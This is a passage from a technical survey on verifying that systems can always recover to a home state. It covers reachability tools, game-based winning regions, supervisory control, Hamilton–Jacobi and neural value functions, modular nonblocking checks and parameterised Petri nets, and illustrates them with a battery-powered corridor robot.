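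For nonlinear dynamics, Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared six tools on seven benchmarks, two of which have some hybrid features, but did not rank the tools. The models are small, such as a chemical reaction with three variables and a pair of coupled oscillators, because the difficulty comes from how strongly the dynamics curve and how large the initial set is. Someone with a nonlinear model of a few hundred variables should not expect the results for linear models to carry over.

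The competition has no category for inner bounds, and its linear category uses under-approximations only to construct random problems that the tools should fail to verify. The best recent evidence is therefore the prototype of Goubault and colleagues, which they describe as in no way optimised. On the problem of finding all points in a plane that a moving robot arm does not hit, it took 5.3 seconds to classify all but 9.2% of the area and 291 seconds to classify all but 0.8%. This problem has only two free variables, far fewer than the linear outer bounds handle, and the number of boxes generally grows exponentially with the number of variables.

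### Recognising a bad run

The most common failure is a flowpipe that grows far too wide. Its width should roughly follow how neighbouring trajectories spread or converge, so a reviewer can check it by simulating a few hundred runs and plotting them over the flowpipe. If the runs stay in a narrow band while the flowpipe keeps widening, the extra width comes from the tool's wrapping or linearisation error. If any run leaves the flowpipe by more than the simulation's own error, the flowpipe is wrong.

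Sometimes the sets stay finite but are too wide to decide anything. In the robot arm problem, the simplest version of the algorithm left 93% of the area undecided and found no inner bound. The usual response is to make the boxes smaller, but that may not be enough. On a one-variable example, the undecided share fell from 19% to 7% with boxes a tenth as wide, then stalled at about 6% however small they became. The remaining error came from a parameter that the algorithm still treated as one wide interval. Splitting that parameter as well reduced the share to nearly zero. When refinement stops helping, the cause may therefore be a variable that the tool isn't splitting.

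Some successful runs prove less than they seem to because they solve an easier version of the problem. The competition's gearbox model is so sensitive to its starting position that the organisers use initial sets much smaller than the original one. They note that one could cover the full range by splitting it and combining the results. Two of the three powertrain versions start from 5% and 30% of the original set. A result that covers only sampled moments can also miss a failure, such as a battery running out between two samples. Along with the running time, a reviewer should ask for the initial set, the time step and whether the result covers all times or only sampled ones.

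Finally, the horizon may be shorter than the recovery. From x = 5, the robot needs five seconds to get home, so a four-second flowpipe that contains no empty-battery state does not prove that it gets home. The gearbox benchmark builds the deadline into the check. It requires the gears to mesh within 0.2 seconds, so the tools add a clock and forbid every state in which the clock reads 0.2 or more and the gears are still free. This is sound only if the model cannot get stuck before the deadline, since a run that stops early never enters the forbidden set.

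A check that the system recovers within a deadline must still cover every state that normal operation can reach, however long it runs. For the platoon over unlimited time, CORA enlarged the reachable set at time 50 by 1% and then checked that the system re-enters the enlarged set. If the whole set returns into itself, the flowpipe up to that return also contains every state reached later, so checking recovery from every set in the flowpipe is enough for unlimited operation.

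## Hostile environments: recovery as a game

AG EF H does not distinguish moves the system chooses from moves that happen to it, so a run back to H counts as recovery even if it depends on the weather.

Suppose a gust of wind may strike the corridor robot on any move, and the move then uses two units of charge instead of one. A robot that meets a gust with only one unit left stops where it is with an empty battery. EF H is still true at (5, 5), because five calm moves take the robot home, but a single gust on the way strands it. To guarantee getting home, the robot needs two units for every cell, b ≥ 2x. Some run leads home from 66 of the 121 states, but only 36 of these satisfy b ≥ 2x. From the other 30, whether the robot gets home depends on the gusts.

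In this corridor, the AG part would expose the problem because it also covers gusts. If the robot sets off from (5, 5) and a gust strikes, it ends up at (4, 3), from which no run leads home, so AG EF H is false. A k-step check that wrongly puts the gusts under "there exists" and starts only from the states where the robot turns round never checks whether the robot can get home from (4, 3), and returns "yes".

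AG EF H can be true even when the environment can prevent recovery just by obstructing the system. Suppose there is no wind, but a person may stand in a doorway between the robot and its charger, and can stay or leave at each step. The robot can wait without using charge, and there is always a run on which the person leaves. AG EF H is therefore true, even though the person could stay for ever and keep the robot from its charger.

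How much this matters depends on why the person is there. If the person walks away with a probability of at least 10% each minute, the chance that the robot is still waiting after an hour is at most about 0.2%. More generally, if a finite model satisfies AG EF H and the environment picks each of its possible moves with some fixed positive probability, a robot that always follows a shortest way home gets there with probability 1. Every state it can reach still has a way home, so it keeps getting new chances. AG EF H is therefore a reasonable requirement when the environment moves at random like this. It may not be enough if the person is an adversary, or a colleague with a good reason to stand in the doorway, because either may block the robot indefinitely.

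### Computing the winning region

To require recovery whatever the environment does, we treat each step as a move by the agent followed by one of several possible outcomes, which the environment picks. The *winning region* W contains the states from which the agent can force a return to H. A program can compute it as follows:

1. Start with W = H.
2. Add every state in which the agent has a move whose every outcome is already in W, and record that move.
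3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The ordinary backward search differs only in step 2, where a single outcome in W is enough. In the corridor with gusts, W grows from 11 states to 20, 27, 32, 35 and finally 36. It never includes (1, 1), because a gust on the last move would leave the robot at (1, 0). In the corridor with the doorway, W never includes the states behind an occupied doorway, because the person may still be there after the robot waits.

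The recorded moves are a recovery policy. If a state joined W in round n, all outcomes of its recorded move joined earlier, so the agent gets home in at most n moves. From a state outside W, every move has at least one outcome that is also outside W, so the environment can keep the agent outside W forever. The algorithm therefore determines which side wins from each state and gives that side a winning strategy.

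W also yields a controller for normal operation, which allows a move only if all its outcomes lie in W. The worst outcome of an outward move from (x, b) is (x + 1, b − 2), which is in W exactly when b ≥ 2x + 4. We earlier assumed this guard for a corridor with patches of carpet, and here the algorithm derives it. Under this guard the robot can go no farther than cell 3, which it reaches only if its first two moves are calm. If there is a gust on every move, it turns back at (2, 6). The guarantee therefore shortens its range from five cells to at most three.

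If the environment can push the system from a home state out of W, the agent may return home once but never again. The program should remove any such state from H and recompute W, repeating until every remaining home state has a move that keeps the system in W. The resulting controller allows exactly the moves after which the agent can still force repeated returns.

### What an opponent adds to the cost

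On an explicit graph, computing W once takes linear time because the program uses each arrow only once. For each move, the program keeps a count of the outcomes not yet in W. When a state joins W, the program lowers the count of every move that can lead to it. When a move's count reaches zero, the program adds the state that move starts from, if it isn't already in W. If home states must be removed, the program may need one pass for each of them, so the worst case is roughly quadratic.

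The opponent matters more when the model is a program or a set of modules whose graph is exponentially larger than its description. Without an opponent, an algorithm can guess a path one step at a time and remember only the current state and a step count, so reachability needs only polynomial memory. With an opponent, the algorithm has to account for every possible reply, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can exist for it, which is widely believed but unproven for reachability without an opponent. In practice, both kinds of search can run out of memory, and decision diagrams can help. Step 2 is one more operation on sets, with a "for all" over outcomes inside a "there exists" over moves.

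Adding an opponent raises the difficulty most for *recursive state machines*, which model programs whose procedures call one another. Reachability for these machines takes polynomial time, while the game version is EXPTIME-complete, as Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi (2014) recall in *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata*.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers have their own theory for constructing controllers of event-driven systems, called *supervisory control*. They model the system as a finite automaton whose transitions are labelled with events. A supervisor can forbid *controllable* events, such as a robot's departure from a room, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown, and it never makes an event happen. The designer marks certain states, often those in which a task is complete. A controlled system is *nonblocking* if every sequence of events that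 can occur has a continuation that ends in a marked state. If the marked states are the home set H, nonblocking is the property AG EF H.

The standard synthesis deletes every state from which no remaining path leads to a marked state, and every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted one. It repeats this until there is nothing more to delete. The supervisor then forbids the controllable events that lead to deleted states. The result is the most permissive nonblocking supervisor.

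This approach treats the environment as hostile when it could do irreversible damage and as cooperative when the system needs its help. No uncontrollable event may take the system out of the remaining states, but the path home may depend on uncontrollable events that never occur. *Reactive synthesis*, which constructs a controller from a temporal-logic specification, instead requires every run to satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. If the specification is "reach H", the winning region is the set of states from which synthesis succeeds.

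| Property | A state counts if some move has ... | Corridor with gusts | Robot behind an occupied doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some run leads home (EF H) | at least one outcome that already counts | 66 states | counts |
| Nonblocking under a supervisor | at least one outcome that already counts, and none that leads to a deleted state | 36 states | counts |
| Forced return | only outcomes that already count | 36 states | does not count |

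Supervisory control and reactive synthesis give the same answer for the gusts, because a gust does lasting damage, but different answers for the doorway, where the environment can only cause delay.

Nonblocking also lets the robot put off its return. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (Jiao, Zhang and Cai, 2021) gives the example of a robot that patrols five zones. The robot can recharge in zones 0 and 3, the marked states. It must never enter zone 4 and must keep returning to inspect zone 1. An established method for systems that run forever produced a supervisor that let the robot shuttle between two zones without ever recharging.

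Jiao and colleagues add a separate condition that every endless run visits a marked state infinitely often. Adding the charging zones to the list of zones that the robot has to keep visiting would not work, because the usual condition for endless runs requires only that the robot visit some zone on the list again and again. The robot could then keep recharging and never return to zone 1. The separate condition is inevitability, and it forbids the robot to postpone recharging forever, even by its own choice. This is stricter than necessary for a system that only has to stay recoverable.

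### Hybrid games

Reachability without an opponent is a game in which the opponent has no choices, so games are undecidable wherever ordinary reachability is. Both are undecidable for automata with three stopwatches. Games on timed automata remain decidable because the region construction still works, but solving them takes exponential time.

An opponent can also make a decidable problem undecidable. Krishna and colleagues compare one-player and two-player versions of *recursive timed automata*, in which one timed automaton can call another like a subroutine. On return, a clock either goes back to its value before the call or keeps its new value. With two clocks, the game is undecidable, but the one-player problem is not known to be. With three clocks, both are undecidable. Such differences usually arise because a player who simulates a two-counter machine has to prove that the simulation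 is correct. An opponent can check this by challenging any step, so the construction needs fewer clocks.

Reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular hybrid automata, but Krishna and colleagues prove it undecidable for recursive timed automata with five clocks in the one-player game and three in the two-player game. They also show that both games are decidable if each call restores either all the clocks or none of them. Without such restrictions, a tool for hybrid games can at best look for an inner bound on the winning region.

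### The value function

For continuous motion, a differential equation can describe the winning region. This method, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, covers systems of the form dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where the agent chooses the control u and the environment chooses the disturbance d at every moment. It uses a function r that is positive exactly in H. For a docking zone within 0.1 of the charger, r(x) = 0.1 − x works. A run's score is the highest value of r during the run before a deadline T, so the score is positive exactly when the run reaches H in time.

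The *value function* V(x, t) is the score of a run that starts in state x at time t when the agent maximizes the score and the environment minimizes it. The agent can force a return where V is positive, and the environment can prevent one where V is negative. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance respond to the agent's past and present control but not to its future choices.

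As the system moves, V changes at the rate ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u, d). The agent's influence and the environment's combine in the *Hamiltonian*

Ham(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

and for the task of reaching H, V solves

max{ r(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + Ham(x, ∇V) } = 0, with V(x, T) = r(x).

The first term keeps V from falling below the score that the system has right now. Wherever V is higher than that, the second term is zero, so V stays constant along a run on which both sides play their best. For the task of *staying* in a region where some function q is positive, the equation is

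min{ q(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + Ham(x, ∇V) } = 0, with V(x, T) = q(x),

and here V can never exceed the present value of q. A third equation combines the two, for an agent that has to reach H without leaving the permitted region on the way.

Suppose the corridor robot drives at a speed of up to 1 in either direction, and wind can add or subtract up to 0.5. Ignoring the battery, V(x, 0) is 0.1 − x + 0.5T, capped at 0.1. The coefficient 0.5 is the homeward speed the robot can guarantee in any wind. With ten seconds to go, V is positive for x below 5.1, so the robot can force a return from there. A reviewer should first check that the code takes the minimum over d, because taking the maximum by mistake assumes the wind always blows homeward and raises the limit to 15.1.

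The slope of V jumps at x = 0.5T, so the equation has no ordinary solution there. Mathematicians instead use a generalised solution, the *viscosity solution*. Hirsch and colleagues prove that it exists and is unique even when the target and the obstacles move.

They also give an example that matters for any system with several places of refuge. A state starts at −2 and moves for four seconds at velocity u + d, where the agent picks u between 0 and 1 and the environment picks d between −1 and 1. The agent has two possible goals: to enter the interval from −1 to 1 at some time, or to be below 1 at the end. The environment can prevent the first by holding d at −1 and the second by holding d at 1, but it cannot prevent both in the same run, because a run that ends at 1 or higher must have entered the interval.

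In cooperative recovery, the states that can reach one of two docks are those that can reach the first plus those that can reach the second. In a game, combining these two sets can miss states from which the agent is certain to reach one of the docks but the environment decides which. A tool that solves for each dock separately is sound, but it may report that recovery is impossible when it isn't.

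### The cost of a grid

The standard solver stores V on a grid and works backward from T, updating each point from its neighbours. With 100 points per axis, three dimensions need a million values, or 8 megabytes at eight bytes each. Six dimensions need 10¹² values, about 8 terabytes, and a seventh multiplies that by 100. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, call systems with more than six dimensions intractable for grids. A quadrotor model with position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity has 13 dimensions.

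The values on the grid are approximations. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that even accurate numerical schemes make errors at the kinks, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be. A computed value slightly above zero therefore doesn't prove that recovery can be forced unless the solver also supplies an error bound.

### Neural value functions

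DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training picks random states and times, measures how much the network violates the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. It begins near the deadline, where V is known, and gradually works backward. If the violation were zero everywhere, the network would equal the true value function, but in practice some violation always remains, and even a small average violation can still leave large errors in V.

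Feng and colleagues tested plain DeepReach on a simple model of a drone that moves vertically between floor and ceiling, with its motor strength as a third variable. It converged to a solution that makes no physical sense and greatly overstates the safe region. Adding approximate values of V from simulated trajectories to the training data reduced the mean squared error from 7.81 to 0.009.

They also check the trained network by running the learned controller from sampled states that the network rates as safe, and raising the threshold for "safe" until few enough of the runs fail. This gives a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ that at most 0.1% of the remaining region is unsafe. With this test, 76% of the state space counted as safe for a seven-dimensional racing car, 94% for a 13-dimensional quadrotor and 97% for a 40-dimensional network of one publisher and its subscribers. Plain DeepReach got 0%,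 71% and 38%.

Such a test scales well because the number of samples it needs does not depend on the dimension. If about 37,000 random states all pass, one can claim a failure rate below 0.1% at this confidence, whether the model has 4 variables or 40. But this bound applies to a randomly chosen state. It does not show where the failures lie, and a controller or an adversary may well steer the system towards them.

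None of these tests includes a hostile disturbance, and adding one would weaken what they show. When the agent makes all the moves, one successful simulation shows that its starting state is safe, up to simulation error, but when an opponent also moves, it shows only that the agent succeeded against that particular opponent.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Contract2Reach* that volume measurements can hide errors at the boundary of the safe region. On the 40-dimensional model, the method of Feng and colleagues wrongly labelled only 0.25% of its safe region. But the region's boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% of the two-dimensional slices they compared with a reference solution, and there was no boundary in 9%. These slices take up almost none of the 40-dimensional volume, so errors in them barely affect the average.

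Their own method gets the number of curves wrong in 27% of the slices and never loses the boundary, but 3% of the region it labels safe is mislabeled. It trains one network per time step to match a target that blends the value at the next step with the value a short distance ahead. The blend makes each exact update shrink the remaining error by a fixed factor. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the true V as the steps get smaller. The proof does not bound the error of a trained network, and their experiments have no opponent.

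Solanki and colleagues do prove a bound for the trained network itself. If the network misses the final condition by at most ε₁ and violates the equation by at most ε₂ everywhere, its value at time t differs from the true one by at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t). As with neural certificates, training alternates with a search for violations, which here are errors larger than ε₁ or ε₂. The solver dReal does the search, and the bound holds once it proves there are none. The bound also assumes that no relevant trajectory leaves the region dReal searched.

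The bound is two-sided, so it gives both an outer and an inner set, but it limits the size of the problem. The paper's only case study is a point mass with two variables, position and velocity, and a network with 16 neurons. dReal certified a total error of 0.30 in 23 minutes and, after more training, 0.243 in 92 minutes. An attempt to certify 0.2187 failed. The paper states a squared radius of 0.5 for the initial set, which means the score runs from −0.5 at the centre of that set to 0 at its edge. An error of 0.243 is about half that range.

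*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) biases the errors instead of bounding them. It solves the avoid problem, where V ≤ 0 marks the states from which the environment can force a crash, so underestimating V is the safe error. The network's formula keeps the estimate from exceeding the value at the final time, and the training loss pushes it below the true solution by a chosen margin ε. A further term keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, which Givens and colleagues found it would otherwise do.

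The paper proves that the exact solution of the shifted equation lies below the true V by at most ε times the remaining time. For the trained network, it estimates the largest violation from 200,000 samples, and this estimate covers 99% of the region with 99.9% confidence. The theorem needs a bound that holds everywhere, so the paper does not claim a formal certificate.

In a six-dimensional model of two aircraft, the bias helped ConDR classify only 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, against 1.2% for DeepReach. But when the learned controller took over in dangerous situations, it still collided in 7.8% of runs against a learned adversary, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach. These runs started in states that a reference solution had confirmed as safe, so a perfect controller would have had no collisions.

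| Method | Guarantee for the trained network | Dimensions | Hostile disturbance in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues (CARe) | solver-certified error bound throughout the region | 2 | no |
| Givens and colleagues (ConDR) | sampled bound on 99% of the region | 3, 6, 9, 13 | in 3 and 6 only |
| Feng and colleagues | at most 0.1% of the claimed safe region fails, by sampling | 3, 7, 13, 40 | no |
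| Lee and colleagues (Contract2Reach) | none; measured error rates only | 3, 13, 40 | no |

### Avoiding failure and reaching home

The tests of the three methods that go beyond two dimensions all concern avoidance, which does not imply recovery, as the miserly robot in the corridor shows.

ConDR also can't be adapted to recovery just by replacing the obstacle with the home set. In avoidance, the environment steers towards the set and the agent steers away, so for recovery the two have to swap roles. ConDR also enlarges the computed set, which is safe when the set contains states that lead to a crash. In recovery, the set is the winning region, the states from which the agent can force its way home. An outer bound on that region can produce a false "yes" for a state outside it, so the loss would have to shrink the estimate instead. With a two-sided bound such as CARe's, it is enough to use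 the inner set.

Avoidance becomes useful again once there is an inner bound on W. During normal operation, the agent needs a controller that keeps it out of the region outside W. If the computed W is too small, or the avoidance solver enlarges the region to avoid, the agent only turns back earlier. For the corridor robot with gusts, such errors might stop it at cell 2 instead of cell 3, but they would not strand it.

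## Models made of modules: checking the parts instead of the whole

Engineers usually build large systems from modules, and each new module multiplies the number of combined states. Checking would take far less work if we could examine each module separately and conclude that the whole system is recoverable. This works if the modules don't interact, because each can return to its home state in turn while the others stay as they are, but it can fail once they share anything.

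Suppose two robots recharge at a station with one dock and one cable. A robot needs both to charge and releases both when it finishes. Robot 1 takes the dock first, and robot 2 takes the cable first. A robot is home when it holds nothing. Alone, each robot cycles through three states (holding nothing, one item or both), so it can always finish and return home.

Together, the two robots have six reachable states. In one, neither robot holds anything. In four others, one robot holds one or both items and can finish. In the sixth, robot 1 holds the dock and robot 2 holds the cable, so each waits for the other's item and neither can ever go home. The separate checks missed this because they treated the dock and the cable as available whenever a robot needed them. They therefore used an outer bound on what each robot can do, but checking a "possibly" property requires an inner bound.

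A combination of modules can also fail when the modules don't compete for anything. Suppose two machines move in step with a common clock. One is home on even ticks and the other on odd ticks, so each keeps returning home, but they are never home together. A search for deadlocks would miss this problem because neither machine ever stops.

### The cost of checking the whole

Researchers in supervisory control theory, who call recoverability nonblocking, have studied this problem the longest. They describe each module as a finite automaton. An event shared by several modules happens in all of them at once, while a module's private events happen independently of the others. The whole system is home when every module is home. The question is whether modules that are nonblocking on their own are still nonblocking together.

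*Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) shows how the complexity of checking nonblockingness depends on the number of modules and on what they share. The results apply to deterministic modules, in which each event has only one outcome in each state.

| Modules | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|
| One | linear time |
| A fixed number | polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of modules |
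| Any number, with one shared event | NP-complete |
| Any number | PSPACE-complete |

Masopust credits the last result to Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) and gives a proof that starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether several automata accept a common sequence of events. That problem is hard because each automaton can keep track of one memory cell of a computer, so a sequence that all of them accept can describe a whole computation.

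The proof then makes every state of these automata a home state and adds a new shared event, x, which each automaton can perform only in an accepting state. After x, the first automaton is away from home and needs a second x to get back. In isolation it can perform the second x, so every module is recoverable. The other automata can't perform x twice, so the combined system gets stuck once all the automata have performed the first x together. This can happen exactly when they all accept some common sequence. A checker for modular recoverability could therefore solve the original problem.

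The problem is easier when the modules share only one event, but it is still NP-complete. This case matters for models of timed systems whose modules share only the tick of a global clock. The proof extends the idea of the two machines that are never home together. It encodes a logical formula in modules that cycle through their states, one per tick. Each variable gets a prime number p and is false at ticks that leave remainder 0 when divided by p and true at ticks that leave remainder 1. Some modules are away from home at every tick that leaves any other remainder, and each clause of the formula has a module that is away exactly when the clause is false.

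If x, y and z are assigned the primes 2, 3 and 5, the clause "x or not y or z" is false at tick 10 and every 30 ticks after that, when x is false, y is true and z is false. Its module therefore needs 30 states. There is a tick at which all modules are home exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. With 20 variables, no clause module needs more than 61 × 67 × 71 = 290,177 states, but the combined pattern repeats only after about 5.6 × 10²⁶ ticks.

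These are worst cases, and many real models are easier. Masopust notes that a checker by Malik, which simply lists states, handled several practical systems of 100 million states on standard computers.

### Simplifying modules without changing the answer

*Compositional verification* composes a few modules, simplifies the result, adds another module and repeats. Flordal and Malik developed the approach for checking nonblocking, as did Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian. Each simplification happens before the remaining modules are added, so it must preserve the verification result whatever those modules are.

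For example, we can compose robot 1 with the dock and the cable, and leave robot 2 for later. This group doesn't determine the order in which robot 2 takes the items, so it has to allow for both orders.

| State | Dock | Cable | Moves by robot 1 | Moves by robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | free | takes the dock → 2 | takes the dock → 4, takes the cable → 5 |
| 2 | robot 1 | free | takes the cable → 3 | takes the cable → 7 |
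| 3 | robot 1 | robot 1 | puts both back → 1 | none |
| 4 | robot 2 | free | none | takes the cable → 6 |
| 5 | free | robot 2 | takes the dock → 7 | takes the dock → 6 |
| 6 | robot 2 | robot 2 | none | puts both back → 1 |
| 7 | robot 1 | robot 2 | none | none |

No other module takes part in robot 1's own moves, so we can simplify in two steps.

1. Robot 1 can go from state 1 to 2, then to 3 and back to 1 without any help. If the complete system can get home from one of these states, it can get home from all three, so we merge them.
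2. State 7 has no moves, so the system is lost there whatever robot 2 is like. In state 5, robot 1 can take the dock and move to state 7, and no partner can prevent it. A system that can reach state 5 is therefore unrecoverable, so we merge states 5 and 7 into one lost state.

This leaves four states. If the partner takes the dock, then the cable, and then puts both back, the model passes through states 4 and 6 and returns to the merged home state. If the partner takes the cable first, the model goes straight to the lost state. The small model gives the same answer as the original for every possible partner, so robot 2 fails the check and a robot that takes the dock first passes. The reduction is small here, but a group with thousands of internal states and only a few shared events can shrink much more.

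When robot 1's moves are treated as private, two definitions of "nonblocking" can give different results. Masopust's definition requires every sequence of events to have a continuation that ends at home. If we record only robot 2's events, the two robots pass this test even though they can deadlock. After "take the cable", for example, the sequence can continue with "take the dock" and "put both back", because robot 1 may have done nothing in the meantime. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, instead require a path to a marked state from every reachable state, which is recoverability. The two definitions agree for deterministic automata, but private moves usually make an automaton nondeterministic. Masopust notes that a nondeterministic automaton can pass the sequence test even if one of its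 states has no way home. A reviewer should therefore check which definition a tool uses.

In *Transforming Opacity Verification to Nonblocking Verification in Modular Systems*, Mohajerani and Lafortune (2019) report using the compositional approach to check a system of 4,000 automata in under a minute on a standard laptop. Even if each automaton had only two states, there would be about 10¹²⁰⁴ combinations of states.

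But the property checked was opacity, which holds if an observer can never be certain that the system is in a secret state. The check uses a model of what the observer can infer and, as in the earlier reduction from reachability to recoverability, adds a trap that the model can enter whenever the observer is certain that the state is secret. The transformed system is nonblocking exactly when the original is opaque. The system checked was also a scaled-up example. The result shows that simplification can make a system with an enormous number of states checkable, but it is weaker evidence about systems in which recovery needs many modules to cooperate.

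### When modules rely on one another

Engineers often verify safety by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They prove that module 1 keeps its guarantee at the next step provided that module 2 has kept its own so far, and they prove the same with the modules swapped. If both guarantees hold at the start, both always hold. This reasoning is sound even though each proof assumes the other module's guarantee. If a guarantee failed, there would be a first step at which one did, and both modules would have kept their guarantees until then. The two proofs rule out such a step.

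The same reasoning fails for recovery. In the deadlock, robot 1 can put the dock back if robot 2 can put the cable back, and robot 2 can put the cable back if robot 1 can put the dock back. Both statements are true, yet neither robot can act. There is no first violation, because each statement depends on what the other robot could do later.

To make the argument sound, we can number the guarantees and let each rely only on guarantees with smaller numbers. Suppose both robots take the dock first:

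1. A robot that holds the cable will put both items back. This relies on nothing, because the robot already has the dock.
2. A robot that holds the dock will put it back. The robot may have to wait for the cable, so this relies on guarantee 1.

From every reachable state, whichever robot holds anything can therefore finish, and the system can return to its home state. With the original orders, a robot that holds the cable may still be waiting for the dock. Guarantees 1 and 2 then rely on each other, so no numbering works.

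The guarantee must also be that robot 2 will put the cable back, not just that it can. If robot 2 can put the cable back whenever the dock is taken, AG EF H holds for the original orders too, but robot 2 may still keep the cable for ever, like the person in the doorway. Robot 1 can rely on "robot 2 will put the cable back within five minutes", and an outer bound on robot 2's behaviour is enough to prove this.

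Goorden and colleagues use one-way reliance between modules to show that a model is nonblocking without searching its states. They consider industrial systems whose modules share no events. Each requirement has the form "this event needs that condition", where the condition refers to the states of other modules. In the *dependency graph*, each module is a node and the requirements determine the arrows. If the graph has no cycles and the model follows some other easily checked rules, the modules and requirements together are already nonblocking.

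The reason is easiest to see if each module can get from any of its states to any other whenever its conditions hold. Suppose a tunnel's barrier can move only while the fans are running, and the fans can start only while the power is on. To return everything to its home state, an operator first turns on the power and the fans if necessary and moves the barrier home, since nothing depends on the barrier. The fans can then return home without disturbing the barrier, and the power can return last.

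If the graph has cycles, Goorden and colleagues run controller synthesis only on the modules that lie on them. This can give an answer when synthesis on the full model would not. When they tried several existing synthesis methods on full models of infrastructure, they ran out of memory if they chose the wrong method.

The test can be inconclusive even when a system is recoverable. For example, two robots that both take the dock first form a recoverable system, but each may take the dock only if the other doesn't hold it, so the graph has a cycle. The numbered guarantees prove recoverability here because they distinguish holding the dock from holding the cable, whereas the graph shows only that each robot depends on the other.

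### Any number of modules

A designer may want to know whether a system is recoverable for every number of modules, for example because customers will keep adding robots. Checking a few small cases doesn't settle this. *Home Spaces and Invariants to Analyze Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2024) analyses a tiny Petri net that shows why. For one value of its parameter, the net works like a machine that swaps three coins for a voucher, and a voucher plus one coin for four coins. The number of coins plus three times the number of vouchers never changes.

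With four or five coins, both swaps always remain possible. With six, a customer can swap twice and end up with two vouchers and no coins, which leaves the machine stuck, so adding resources can create a deadlock. Memmi proves that the net keeps working exactly when the total is more than three and not a multiple of three, and gives the corresponding condition for other exchange rates.

For larger nets, Memmi starts from the invariants and narrows the home set step by step. One example models telephone calls between x callers and y people who answer. When a caller picks up, a signal goes to the other side, where somebody answers and sends a signal back. Either party can hang up at any time, which sends another signal, and nobody becomes idle again before receiving the other side's signals. The question is whether the system can always return to the state where everyone is idle and no signals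 remain.

Three sums stay constant in this net. Two of them always equal x and one always equals y:

- callers who are idle, talking or waiting after hanging up, plus pick-up and answer signals = x
- idle callers, plus pick-up signals, plus people on the answering side who are talking, plus their hang-up signals = x
- callers who are talking, plus answer signals, plus callers' hang-up signals, plus idle people on the answering side = y

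To return to the home state, callers first hang up if they are talking or have an answer signal waiting. The answering side then receives all their hang-up signals. By the third sum, all y people on the answering side are now idle. Any who still have an open line from an earlier call hang up too.

With these terms at zero, the first two sums imply that the number of waiting callers equals the number of hang-up signals for them to receive, so every waiting caller can become idle. Only unanswered pick-up signals can remain. At least one person on the answering side is free and can answer them one at a time, and both parties can hang up after each. The argument requires only that x and y are both at least 1, so it covers every size.

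Knowing that the idle state is always reachable makes it easier to check whether a transition can always happen again later. Memmi (2025), in *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets*, shows that every transition that can happen at all from the idle state has this property. For any fixed net, even one with infinitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether a transition can happen from that state.

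The same question arises in business software, about the number of cases that a process handles at once. A *workflow net* is a Petri net with a start place and a final place, and each token in the start place represents a case, such as an insurance claim. The net is *k-sound* if, starting from k cases, it can always reach the state with k tokens in the final place and none elsewhere. This is recoverability with completion as the home set, and process analysts call it the option to complete. Real processes often lack it. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found flaws such as deadlocks in over 20% of the instances in a reference model from the software company SAP.

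Deciding soundness for one case is EXPSPACE-complete, while deciding *generalised soundness*, a stronger property that requires soundness for every number of cases, is only PSPACE-complete.

This advantage disappears if the process can cancel work, which the model represents by transitions that empty several places at once. Blondin and colleagues give a net that is sound for one case but not for two, because a transition meant to clean up after one case also deletes the tokens of the other, so the net ends with one finished case instead of two. They prove that generalised soundness is undecidable for nets with such resets. Soundness for one case was already known to be undecidable for these nets.

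Blondin and colleagues also found a decidable property between soundness for one case and soundness for every number of cases. Every net that is sound for every number of cases has this property, and every net that has it is sound for one case. By checking it, an algorithm can always correctly answer either "sound for one case" or "not sound for every number of cases". If both are true of a net, the algorithm may return either. Its worst-case running time is far too high for immediate use, but they suggest that other properties between the two kinds of soundness might be easier to check.

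*CTL\* Model Checking on Infinite Families of Finite-State Labeled Transition Systems* (Pettinau and Matheja, 2026) describes a method that can check AG EF H on every member of a family of finite models at once. A *graph grammar* defines the family. It starts from a placeholder, and each rule replaces a placeholder with a piece of graph that may contain further placeholders. Each piece connects to the rest of the graph at a fixed number of states.

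The station whose robots all take the dock first is such a family. Its graph has one state in which no robot holds anything. Each robot adds a loop through two more states, one in which it holds the dock and one in which it holds both items. The grammar needs one rule that attaches another loop and one that stops.

To find out whether home is reachable from a state, a program only needs to know, for each piece of the graph, which connecting states can reach one another through it and which can reach home inside it. There are finitely many possibilities, so the program can collect all that occur, first for what may fill each placeholder and then for what may surround it. It then marks the states in each rule from which some run leads home, and in a second pass checks that the system can never reach an unmarked state. In the robot example, every loop leads back to the shared home state no matter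 how many other loops there are, so the station is recoverable for any number of robots.

Pettinau and Matheja prove the method sound and complete for all of CTL\*, so it always gives the correct answer for a family that has such a grammar. Their prototype checked AG EF for Sierpinski triangles of every size in 0.60 seconds. It took 42.65 seconds to prove the correctness of a protocol that lets any number of diners find out whether one of them has paid for the meal without learning who. Checking one property of a model of bank robberies took almost five minutes. The worst-case size of the computation grows exponentially with the number of placeholders in a rule and with the square of the number of connecting states. Pettinau and Matheja confirm that the prototype scales poorly with both numbers.

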